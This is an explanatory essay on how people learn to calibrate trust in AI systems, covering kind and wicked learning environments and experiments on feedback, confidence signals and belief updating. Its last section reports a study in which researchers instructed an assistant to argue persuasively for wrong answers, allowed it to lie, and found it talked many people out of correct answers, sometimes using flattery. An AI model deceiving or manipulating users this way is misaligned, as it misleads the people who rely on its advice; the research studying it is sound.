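# Learning When to Trust AI: Kind and Wicked Learning Environments and the Limits of Feedback

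## Kind and wicked learning environments, and what it means to calibrate trust

Anyone who uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide which of its answers to accept, which to check and which to ignore. Instructions and published test scores help, but people learn much of this from experience, by seeing how earlier answers turned out and adjusting. Psychologists studied such learning in doctors, forecasters and managers long before AI systems were widely used, and found that people learn well from experience in some settings and badly in others. They call a learning environment *kind* when its feedback is accurate, plentiful and representative of the cases where the person will use the lesson. In a *wicked* environment, the feedback is missing, misleading or systematically unlike those cases, and a person can be confident but wrong even after years of practice.

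### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief about how likely an AI system is to be right, or to do what the person wants. Reliance is what the person does with the AI's advice, such as following it, checking it or ignoring it. One can change without the other. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs about an AI, separates three failures: feedback may leave the belief unchanged, move it in the right direction but too little, or change the belief without changing the person's reliance on the AI. A researcher who measures only trust will miss the third failure.

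Some researchers define trust more broadly. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) treat it as a willingness to delegate and to accept vulnerability, and distinguish it from trustworthiness, meaning the system's own competence and reliability. They asked participants for separate ratings of trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, but participants could hardly tell the ratings apart. The narrower definition also has a practical advantage, because we can compare a person's belief that a system is right with how often it is right.

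Trust in an AI is calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right, both overall and for each type of case. Suppose an accountant asks an AI 200 tax questions, 100 about wages and 100 about foreign income. The AI gets 90% of the wage questions right and 60% of the others, which makes 150 correct answers, or 75%. If the accountant gives every answer a 75% chance of being right, her trust matches the AI's overall accuracy, but it is 15 percentage points too low for wages and 15 points too high for foreign income.

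The mistake leaves her with fewer correct answers. If she would get 70% of either type right on her own, she believes the AI is better than she is, follows it everywhere, and ends with 150 correct answers. Had she known the two rates, she would have followed it on wages and done the foreign income herself, for 160. If she were instead right 80% of the time, the same belief about the AI's accuracy would lead her to ignore it everywhere and get 160 correct answers when she could have had 170. The same error in trust can therefore produce over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on how accurate the accountant is.

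A measurement can miss the error if it doesn't divide the cases finely enough. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. A difference above a chosen threshold counts as over-trust, and one below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust. Over the accountant's whole caseload the difference is zero, so the error doesn't show. The experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026) sorted answers into bins by the AI's stated confidence, then averaged the absolute gap between the AI's accuracy and the accuracy people perceived in each bin, weighted by the number of answers. With the two types of tax question as the bins, the result is ½ × |90 − 75| + ½ × |60 − 75| = 15 points.

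A person who trusts an AI 75% everywhere has to learn to trust it 90% on some tasks and 60% on others. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls forming calibrated trust "fundamentally a learning problem", and reports a study in which AI literacy lowered people's trust in medical AI while general digital literacy raised it. Lessons of that kind shift the overall level of trust, but they would not teach the accountant that the AI is less reliable on foreign income. To learn that, she needs outcome feedback, which means finding out after a decision what the right answer was.

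Experience with an AI system does not automatically lead to calibrated trust. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the United Kingdom each judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. They predicted that participants' calibration would improve over the 15 cases, but it did not. However, the researchers did not tell participants the correct diagnoses, so the result is evidence only about experience without feedback. It leaves open what participants would have learned if they could have checked each case.

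### The typhoid physician and the weather forecaster

Robin Hogarth, a decision researcher at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, introduced the terms kind and wicked in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*. His leading example, which Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, came from the medical author Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for spotting typhoid fever early. He believed he could detect the disease from the look of the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast. His predictions of typhoid always came true, but he was spreading the disease himself because he did not wash his hands between patients. Thomas considered him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary, the New York cook who had spread the disease without falling ill.

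By most ordinary standards, this physician had good feedback: it was frequent, clear and accurate about who fell ill. All his forecasts would have counted as correct, and making more of them would only have made him more confident. To discover his mistake, he would have needed to predict illness in patients he did not touch. His forecasts are an extreme case of a self-fulfilling prediction, which is one that leads to actions that make it come true.

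Hogarth (2003), in *Educar la intuición*, contrasts a meteorologist with a doctor in a busy emergency room. Both know a great deal, but the meteorologist gets better feedback. She forecasts every day, soon learns whether she was right, and has no effect on the weather by forecasting it. The doctor sees how a patient responds in the next hour or so but rarely hears what happened later, because patients go home or move to other departments. He also treats patients according to his diagnosis, which changes the outcome he might have learned from. Calling every patient later would supply the missing outcomes, but they would still partly reflect his treatment.

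The argument behind the terms "kind" and "wicked" predates them. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, traces it to a 1978 paper he wrote with Einhorn, which showed that people's own actions can distort the feedback they get, even in fairly simple tasks. Choosing one option can hide what the other would have led to, and some feedback only makes people more confident in a false belief.

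Most working environments fall somewhere between the forecaster's and the physician's. Hogarth texted 24 executives at random moments, four or five times a day for four to ten working days, and asked about the last decision each had made. They had received feedback, or expected to, on about 65% of their decisions. About 35% of the feedback took a week or more to arrive, and much of it was uninformative. This was a small convenience sample, and Hogarth doubted that it was representative, but it suggests that managers often make decisions without getting feedback they can learn from.

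### Where people learn and where they apply the lesson

Hogarth and colleagues made the distinction more precise in their 2015 paper. Standard statistical inference assumes that the cases a person has seen and the cases still to come are random draws from one population. Hogarth and colleagues argue that people usually face two settings. They learn from cases in a learning setting, L, and apply the lesson to cases in a target setting, T. Whether an environment is kind depends on how well the information in L matches that in T.

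Their example is a personnel manager who learns from past hires how well a test predicts job performance, then uses the test on new candidates. L and T can match or fail to match in six ways, and each has a counterpart for the accountant learning how far to trust her AI.

| Case | How L and T match | The manager and the test | The accountant and the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, kind | They are the same | Scores predict performance perfectly | The AI is always right on wages and always wrong on foreign income, and the same questions keep coming |
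| B, kind | They are the same apart from random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly | The AI is right 90% and 60% of the time, and she has checked 50 random answers of each type |
| C, wicked | L lacks part of T | The firm never hired low scorers, so nobody saw how they would have done | She has checked only answers about wages and now asks about foreign income as well |
| D, wicked | T is only a part of L | Strong candidates have stopped applying and the manager does not know it | Wage questions now go to another office, and she still expects 75% |
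| E, wicked | They overlap in part, for systematic reasons | The people hired got excellent mentors, who lifted their performance | A colleague used to correct the AI's drafts without telling her, and has stopped |
| F, wicked | They have nothing in common | The manager goes by looks, which have no bearing on the work | She goes by polished prose, in a system whose wrong answers are as polished as its right ones |

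Case B is kind because its errors are random, and random errors shrink with more experience. Hogarth and colleagues concede that with enough noise a person may still predict worse in B than in some wicked environments. After 50 checked answers about foreign income, the accountant's estimate of the AI's 60% accuracy will typically be off by about 7 points. After 5,000, it will be off by less than one. In case C, 5,000 checked answers about wages let her estimate the AI's 90% accuracy to within half a point, but when she applies that figure to foreign income, she is 30 points too high. She would have been about 30 points too high after the first 100 answers, and the other 4,900 have only made her more certain.

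In case D, the accountant goes wrong because she pooled the two types of case and the mix then changed. She could have found the 60% in her record by counting foreign income separately. Deciding how much to trust the AI for each type of case therefore guards against a shift in the workload, provided she has picked the types that matter. This doesn't help in case C, because the separate count for foreign income is empty.

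Case E is harder to notice, because the record can be complete and every entry in it true. The typhoid physician is an example. Environments that change over time probably belong here too, according to Hogarth and colleagues, unless the change follows a pattern that people can learn in advance, as they learn the seasons. Users of an AI system seem to be in the same position when its developer keeps replacing it with new versions, because part of what they know describes a system that no longer exists.

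People seldom ask which case they are in and assume by default that L matches T. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, attribute many errors of inference to that assumption. It is understandable, because a decision often needs only a rough sense of direction, and even someone who knows that cases are missing has no obvious way to correct for them. The same assumption underlies survivorship bias, in which people judge a venture's chances from surviving firms, and the hot stove effect, in which one bad experience stops a person from trying again.

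The framework also helps to place the blame for a false conclusion. In a kind environment, the fault lies in how the person handled the information, but in a wicked one, the person may have reasoned soundly from everything they could see. An accountant who over-trusts the AI on foreign income after seeing 5,000 good answers about wages is not especially gullible, and seeing 50 checked answers about foreign income would probably help her more than a lecture on scepticism.

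### When professionals develop real skill

Psychologists have also studied when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Gary Klein had studied people such as fireground commanders, who often make good decisions under pressure without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They name two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be valid, meaning that the available cues predict the outcome, and the person must have an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

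Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, and researchers who interviewed them identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock picking fails the validity condition because if public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasting also fails this condition. Validity does not require certainty. Poker is a high-validity game because good players reliably find the better bets, even though they lose many of them.

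Validity and kindness are different properties. Someone who guesses coin tosses gets immediate, accurate and complete feedback, so the environment is very kind, but its validity is zero. The guesser will learn from the feedback that the tosses can't be predicted. The typhoid physician was in a worse position because his cue appeared to work.

Kahneman and Klein think a person's own confidence does not show whether the conditions hold. Confidence tends to depend on how consistent the evidence seems, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make people very confident. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he had come to know each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but this accurate feedback did not weaken his sense of certainty about each new candidate. He later named that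 feeling the illusion of validity. They consider it safer to evaluate a judgment by looking at the environment in which the person made it and the person's history of learning that environment. By the same reasoning, an accountant who feels she knows when to trust her AI should ask which of its answers she has seen checked.

A person can also be skilled at some tasks in a field and weak at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals. Auditors may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters, the standard example of learners in a kind environment, predict temperature and rainfall better than hail. Both the professionals and the people observing them find it hard to tell where the skill ends. Users face the same difficulty with an AI that is right 90% of the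 time on one type of question and 60% on another.

### Learning the task and learning the AI

Kahneman and Klein ask whether a professional can learn a task. A person who takes advice from an AI has to learn how good the AI is at that task. Discussions of trust often treat these as the same problem, as if an adviser's skill at a hard task must also be hard to judge.

Suppose an investor uses an AI that predicts each day whether a share will rise or fall. The task is close to impossible for people, and probably for the AI. But the investor can check the prediction when the market closes each afternoon, and one small investor's prediction does not move the price. After 400 trading days, the investor's estimate of the AI's hit rate will typically be within 2.5 percentage points of the truth, which is easily close enough to distinguish an AI that guesses at random from one that is right three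 times in four. Distinguishing a hit rate of 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 2,500 trading days, or ten years.

A task can also have high validity but give little feedback. Suppose an AI advises Hogarth's emergency doctor on which patients he can safely send home. Symptoms and test results may predict well who will get worse, but the doctor does not hear about the patients after they leave. He would have little way of telling from his own work whether the AI's advice was excellent or dangerous.

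The user's problem is in one way the easier of the two, because the investor does not need to understand the market, only to track how often the AI is right. But when trust has to vary from case to case, Kahneman and Klein's conditions also apply to judging the AI. Something the user can see, such as the type of question or the AI's stated confidence, has to predict when the AI will be right, and the user needs enough checked answers to learn the pattern. If the AI's errors fell at random across all 200 tax questions, the accountant could do no better than expect 75% accuracy on every question. People in the *Learning to Trust* experiment became better calibrated even when the AI's confidence was higher when it was less likely to be right, because a reliably reversed signal is still informative to anyone who sees the outcomes.

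Calibrating trust seems to depend largely on those outcomes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted to an AI's actual quality when they received feedback based on ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the record that stands in for it. It reports no significant adjustment without that feedback.

Such feedback can fail in four ways. It may be missing, as when nobody ever checks the AI's tax answers and the accountant can judge them only by how they look. It may be selective, as when she learns what happened with the answers she used but never whether the ones she rejected were right. It may come late, as when a tax inspection takes place three years later, after the developer has changed the system and she has forgotten why she agreed with it. Or it may be wrong, as when an inspector approves a faulty return and she remembers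 the AI's mistake as a success.

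## What people learn about an AI when every answer is checked

Laboratory experiments can remove all four failures. The researcher knows the right answer to every question and shows it to the participant straight after each decision, whatever the participant decided. Few people who use AI at work get feedback this good, so these experiments give an idea of how much people can learn from experience at best.

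### Learning to read an AI's confidence

ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers, cognitive scientists at the University of California, Irvine, ran the *Learning to Trust* experiment with 200 online participants. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence in that choice, to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right or wrong, and learned the answer immediately. Each correct judgment earned one cent.

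Participants couldn't check the AI's answers by looking at the dots, because there were equally many of each colour. The AI was right half the time, so always trusting it or always doubting it wouldn't work well either. Only the AI's stated confidence was informative, and Li and Steyvers varied what it meant by randomly assigning each participant to one of four versions of the AI.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Best rule | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
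|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the best rule would have judged about 97% of the answers correctly. Participants with the standard, overconfident and underconfident versions approached that accuracy in a session that typically lasted nine minutes. Those with the overconfident AI improved mainly by learning to doubt it. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten, when they still accepted 92% of its right ones.

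Participants with the reversed AI began below chance because they took high confidence as a sign that an answer was right. They averaged 69% at the end, but 44% of them did not meet Li and Steyvers's standard for learning, which was to judge more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% fell short. Good feedback can evidently teach most people to correct for an AI whose confidence is always too high or too low, but it is much less dependable when they have to give up the idea that a more confident answer is more likely to be right.

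### How one error changes trust

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that gives each person two changeable quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, sets how accurate the person thinks the AI is when it states 50% confidence. Confidence sensitivity, *w*, sets how much that perceived accuracy changes as the stated confidence changes. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is its accuracy as the person perceives it, then

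log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. A higher *b* raises perceived accuracy at every level of confidence. If *w* is zero, the person ignores the stated confidence, and if *w* is negative, the person treats high confidence as a sign of lower accuracy.

After each answer, the person compares *v* with the result *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, *g* − *v*, is the prediction error. Both quantities then move in proportion to it, at a learning rate α:

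new *b* = *b* + α × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + α × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed in the 1970s to describe Pavlovian conditioning.

Li and Steyvers estimate that participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and an average *w* of 0.69. When the AI states 90% confidence, the log-odds of perceived accuracy are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.12, or 89%. If the AI is then wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. Learning rates differed between people and conditions, but 0.18 is near the centre of the range that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting the model. At that rate, *b* falls to 0.439 and *w* to 0.337. The next time the AI states 90% confidence, the log-odds are 0.439 + 0.337 × 2.197 = 1.18, and perceived accuracy is about 76%.

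A single error has lowered trust in the AI by 13 percentage points at that level of confidence. A right answer would have raised it by only one point, because the person expected the AI to be right. Perceived accuracy at 50% confidence also drops, from 65% to 61%, but at 10% confidence it rises from 29% to 43%, because the person now attaches less meaning to the confidence figure. One outcome therefore changes trust at every level of confidence, which helps explain how people can learn so much in 50 rounds. But the model doesn't account for the type of question. An accountant who learned only in this way would lose trust in her AI's confident answers about wages each time it made a confident mistake about foreign income.

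By the end of the experiment, average baseline trust in the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, so participants took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about 13%. Average baseline trust in the underconfident AI had risen to 2.5, so participants took 50% to mean about 92%. With the reversed AI, learners ended with an average *w* of −2.15 and non-learners with 0.01. The non-learners had apparently stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign but never concluded that it was a bad one. When the AI made an error, learners adjusted *w* at a rate of 0.50, compared with 0.015 for non-learners. These rates don't explain why the two groups differed.

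The model's predictions matched 75% of individual judgments, which is good given that two quantities were changing. The task was unusually easy to learn from because the AI's confidence levels for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, and participants never gave an answer of their own that could compete with the AI's.

### Outcomes compared with explanations

Developers often try to earn trust by showing how an AI reached its answer. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared such explanations with outcome feedback in two experiments totaling 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some participants also saw which factors mattered most to the AI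 in general, some saw which had mattered in its estimate for that couple, and some saw no explanation. Within each group, some people learned after every revision what the couple had decided.

Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates towards the AI's. Someone who goes from 40% to 60% when the AI's estimate is 80% has moved half the distance and scores 0.5. They call this behavioural trust, though it measures reliance. Outcome feedback raised the score by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had a smaller effect, which was not consistent across the two experiments or across different ways of computing the score.

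The extra reliance did not make people much more accurate. Feedback reduced their errors modestly in one experiment and not detectably in the other. The AI was right about 79% of the time and did better than the participants on average, so following it more closely should have helped, but feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. When participants had followed the AI and done worse as a result, they gave its next estimate less weight, and their next error tended to be larger.

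An AI with 79% accuracy makes a mistake about one time in five, so a single mistake is little reason to abandon it on the next question. The participants also saw only ten outcomes that counted, which can show that an AI is generally useful but hardly which couples it tends to misjudge.

Feedback may help people use an AI's explanations, provided the explanations are correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants practised predicting an AI's decisions from its explanations and saw after each attempt whether they were right. The group given fully correct explanations was doing better than chance by the seventh practice round, but the groups whose explanations were 85%, 70% or 55% correct never clearly did. The experiment tested whether people could predict the AI, not whether they knew when to trust it, but it suggests that a short period of practice is unlikely to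 teach people to see through slightly faulty explanations.

### Beliefs that do not move

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten questions of each kind. They either handed each question to the AI or answered it themselves, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. After each question, they estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

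The researchers compared these statements with Bayes's rule, the standard account of how far evidence should shift a belief. Suppose a woman believes the AI is 70% accurate, as firmly as if she had seen it get seven of ten answers right. After one error, her tally is seven out of eleven, so her belief should drop to 64%. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which would take her to 67%.

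They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Every 10 extra points of trust at the end of one task added three or four points at the start of another. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, which may be too strict, since a system that is good at one thing is often good at another, and participants could not have known that the experimenters had set the three rates separately. Still, an accountant who starts asking the AI about foreign income will probably carry over some of the trust they developed when asking about wages.

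*The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, reports that 67.3% of stated beliefs did not change at all after feedback. On average, beliefs moved 49% as far as Bayes's rule prescribes across all answers, and 95% as far when only the beliefs that changed are counted. Leaving out the unchanged beliefs is bound to raise the figure, so the 95% does not show that people reason almost perfectly once they start to update. The 49% average combines many beliefs that did not move with a smaller number that did, so it is a poor description of what most participants did on most questions.

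Rounding explains some, but not all, of the cases in which people's stated beliefs stayed the same after they saw an outcome. If someone thinks the AI is right 90% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, one more correct answer should raise their estimate only to 90.9%. If they prefer round numbers, they will say 90% again. Consistent with this, beliefs changed more often when the outcome was further from what the person expected. But across all 30 questions, some participants never changed their stated belief within a task, although the outcomes they saw were as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their beliefs were off by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the other participants.

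People can also lose trust in an AI and still rely on it almost as much. In the original experiment, the decision to hand over a question depended on both trust in the AI and the person's confidence in their own ability. The estimates imply that if someone with a 70% chance of handing over a question loses 10 points of trust in the AI, the chance falls only to about 66%. Continuing to rely on the AI after losing some trust is not always a mistake. An accountant who gets 70% of the answers right by herself should keep following the AI whether she thinks it is right 90% or 75% of the time. She would be making a mistake if she still followed it after her estimate fell to 60%. Biswas and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how often participants did that.

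### When the AI's confidence agrees with the person's own

People who use AI at work usually have their own opinion, so they have to learn what to do with each combination of their confidence and the AI's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) works out mathematically how hard this is when the outcome always becomes known. One of its examples is a doctor who starts a patient on an antibiotic before the laboratory has finished testing the bacteria for resistance. The test result arrives later, whichever drug the doctor chose.

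Suppose the doctor must decide whether to avoid the usual drug because the bacteria may resist it. Her confidence that they will has four levels, and the AI's has ten. That makes 40 combinations, and if she can't infer the best decision for one from the others, she must learn each separately. Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure what she loses while learning as regret, the total amount by which her decisions fall short of those she would have made if she had known the best rule from the start. With |H| levels of human confidence, |B| levels of AI confidence and *T* decisions, they prove that in the worst case regret grows at least in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × *T*), whatever learning method she uses.

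The problem is easier if the two kinds of confidence are aligned, meaning that resistance never becomes less likely as the doctor's or the AI's confidence in it rises. The best rule then sets a cut-off for each level of the doctor's confidence, and she avoids the drug whenever the AI's confidence is above it. She has four cut-offs to learn instead of 40 separate decisions, and every case helps her place one of them. If the AI's confidence is 70% and the bacteria prove not to be resistant, that counts against every cut-off below 70%.

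Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a method whose regret, under perfect alignment, grows at most in proportion to √(|H| × *T* × log *T*), a bound that no longer depends on the number of AI confidence levels. If the AI gave its confidence on a scale of 100 levels instead of ten, a doctor who could not count on alignment would face 400 combinations, but with alignment she would still need only four cut-offs.

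They tested the idea on records from two earlier experiments, one with a card game and one with tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Alignment was imperfect in both, but learning algorithms that relied on it had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately. The exception was a task of guessing people's incomes from census data, where the outcome did not become steadily more likely as the AI's confidence rose. Because algorithms did the learning, these tests show how hard the problem is, not how fast people solve it. But people seem to start with a similar assumption. Li and Steyvers's participants initially expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy, which helped them early on with three versions of the AI and hindered many of them with the fourth.

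### How many checked answers it takes

The number of answers checked limits what even a perfect learner can conclude. Suppose the accountant checks 60 answers and finds no errors. An AI that errs 5% of the time would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting all 60 right. At the usual 95% confidence level, she can rule out error rates above about 5%, but nothing lower. Dividing three by the number of answers approximates this limit, so she would need 300 answers without a mistake to bring it down to 1%.

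Comparing two systems takes more. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their true accuracies. Suppose she wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing one that does not. The number of checked answers she needs from each system is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For accuracies of 90% and 95%, this comes to about 430 answers from each system. The better system makes half as many mistakes, but a person who checks ten answers a day from each would need 43 working days to establish the difference. An audit, which checks a chosen sample of cases in full, can make the answers more representative but does not reduce the number needed.

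Large differences in accuracy show up quickly. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) had 1,224 people predict speed-dating outcomes with the help of a machine-learning model. After 20 predictions, participants learned that the model had got either 55% or 95% of them right. This strongly affected how much they trusted it on the next 20, even though everyone got the same predictions from it that time. Rechkemmer and Yin call it potentially irrational to rely so heavily on so few cases. That seems harsh for a gap this wide, since by the formula above, about 15 answers from each model would be enough to tell them apart. A model with a true accuracy of 55% would get 19 or more out of 20 right only about once in 9,000 attempts. The criticism would be fair if people reacted as strongly to the difference between 18 and 19 right answers.

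People need to see many more answers when their trust has to vary by type of case. With five types of tax question, the accountant needs 430 answers of each type from each system, or 2,150 per system. If one type makes up only 5% of her work, she will go through 8,600 questions to get 430 of that type. It would help if people noticed which errors were most informative, but there is little evidence that they do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. People used it less the more errors they saw, but mistakes on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than mistakes on hard ones.

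Rare, serious errors are the hardest to learn about. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a mistake that would bring a client a heavy penalty. Among accountants who had each checked 500 answers, 61% would have seen no such mistake. Another 30% would have seen exactly one and would estimate the rate at twice its true value. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 answers in a row with no such mistake.

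Most people's own experience will therefore make a rare risk look smaller than it is, and they tend to choose accordingly. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people who learn the odds from experience consistently choose as if they gave too little weight to events with less than a 20% chance of happening. More experience does not always correct this. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* notes that a physician with years of cases may still base decisions on the few that are recent or easy to remember.

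People may not be alarmed by an AI failure even after experiencing it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 365 ratings of ways AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, can fail. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe than others did and were more willing to delegate again. It is unclear which causes which, because people who delegate most will also run into the most failures. But an accountant who once caught her AI inventing a deduction, and corrected it before filing the return, may well worry less about that error than a colleague who has only read about it.

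## What people go by when no answer is checked

People often ask an AI about things they do not know and never learn whether its answer was right. They still form an opinion of the AI, which they can base on how convincing its arguments are, how often it agrees with them and how sure it sounds. These cues can carry some information about accuracy, but they can also make a poor system look good, and without feedback users may never find out.

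### Talking to an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports experiments on whether people can tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one by talking to it. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, and four colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). Another was whether a jar of sourdough starter was half full on day 5 or day 9, if the starter doubled in size every day and filled the jar on day 10. Students in the first experiment got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

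Each participant answered all 30 questions and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The assistant in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as possible for the answer they had chosen, and allowed it to lie. The helpful version argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, the mixed version in two, and the unhelpful version in none. In the fifth conversation, every version argued against the participant's own answer.

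The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and gave about half of them a one-line hint from the assistant instead of each conversation. The fourth compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all 263 people who received advice also got feedback. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

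| Experiment | Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | Sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint | Sure and right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
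| 3, hint | Sure and right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI adviser | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, participants followed an assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions as readily as one that had been right on all four. Participants in the second experiment followed the assistant so often partly because they were unsure of their own answer to the fifth question. In the third experiment, the researchers picked the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always had to argue for a wrong answer. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant talked 48% of people out of a correct answer and the helpful one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

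Feedback on just four conversations produced a wide gap, 67% against 21%. But the 67% also gave up a correct answer. Their reasoning was sound, because they had just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and that the assistant had been right about all four. However, the researchers had chosen the fifth question because the participant was right about it, so even accurate feedback came from a learning setting that did not match the target setting.

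Feedback protected people less when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 61% of participants on the fifth question, although they had just seen it fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants this unsure would have switched by chance. In a survey afterwards, people who had talked to the unhelpful assistant recognised that it was often wrong, but thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

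Comparing hints with conversations helps separate the effect of an adviser's record from that of its skill at arguing. People who got feedback followed good hints more than bad ones, so they did not need a conversation to learn how reliable the source was. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive whatever its record. Among people without feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 48% through conversation and 16% by only stating its answer. The assistant was also more persuasive when its first message included flattery, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they could not tell whether it was the cause.

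The human advisers in the fourth experiment were other participants, whom the researchers also told which answer to defend. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the first conversation, before either had a record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the humans persuaded 50%. A good record then helped the AI far more than it helped the humans, possibly because the humans often explained right answers badly. When defending the right answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations and the AI in about 5%. Because the human advisers were untrained, an expert might have done better. The experiment suggests that trust in these AI assistants starts high and falls when feedback exposes mistakes, so users who get no feedback will probably keep trusting them about as much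 as they did at first.

Participants noticed some difference in the quality of the arguments. After the second experiment, they said that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often than the other two, although they had followed all three equally. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded participants who received no feedback 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. Yet those who had resisted false answers were no more sceptical on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

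Participants had five short conversations in one sitting, which is a small part of a regular user's experience, and they earned nothing for being right. The assistant also defended answers that the researchers had assigned to it, whereas an assistant that makes a mistake on its own may express doubt or back down. GPT-4.5 is an old model, but the stronger GPT-5 was at least as persuasive and never conceded in 702 conversations.

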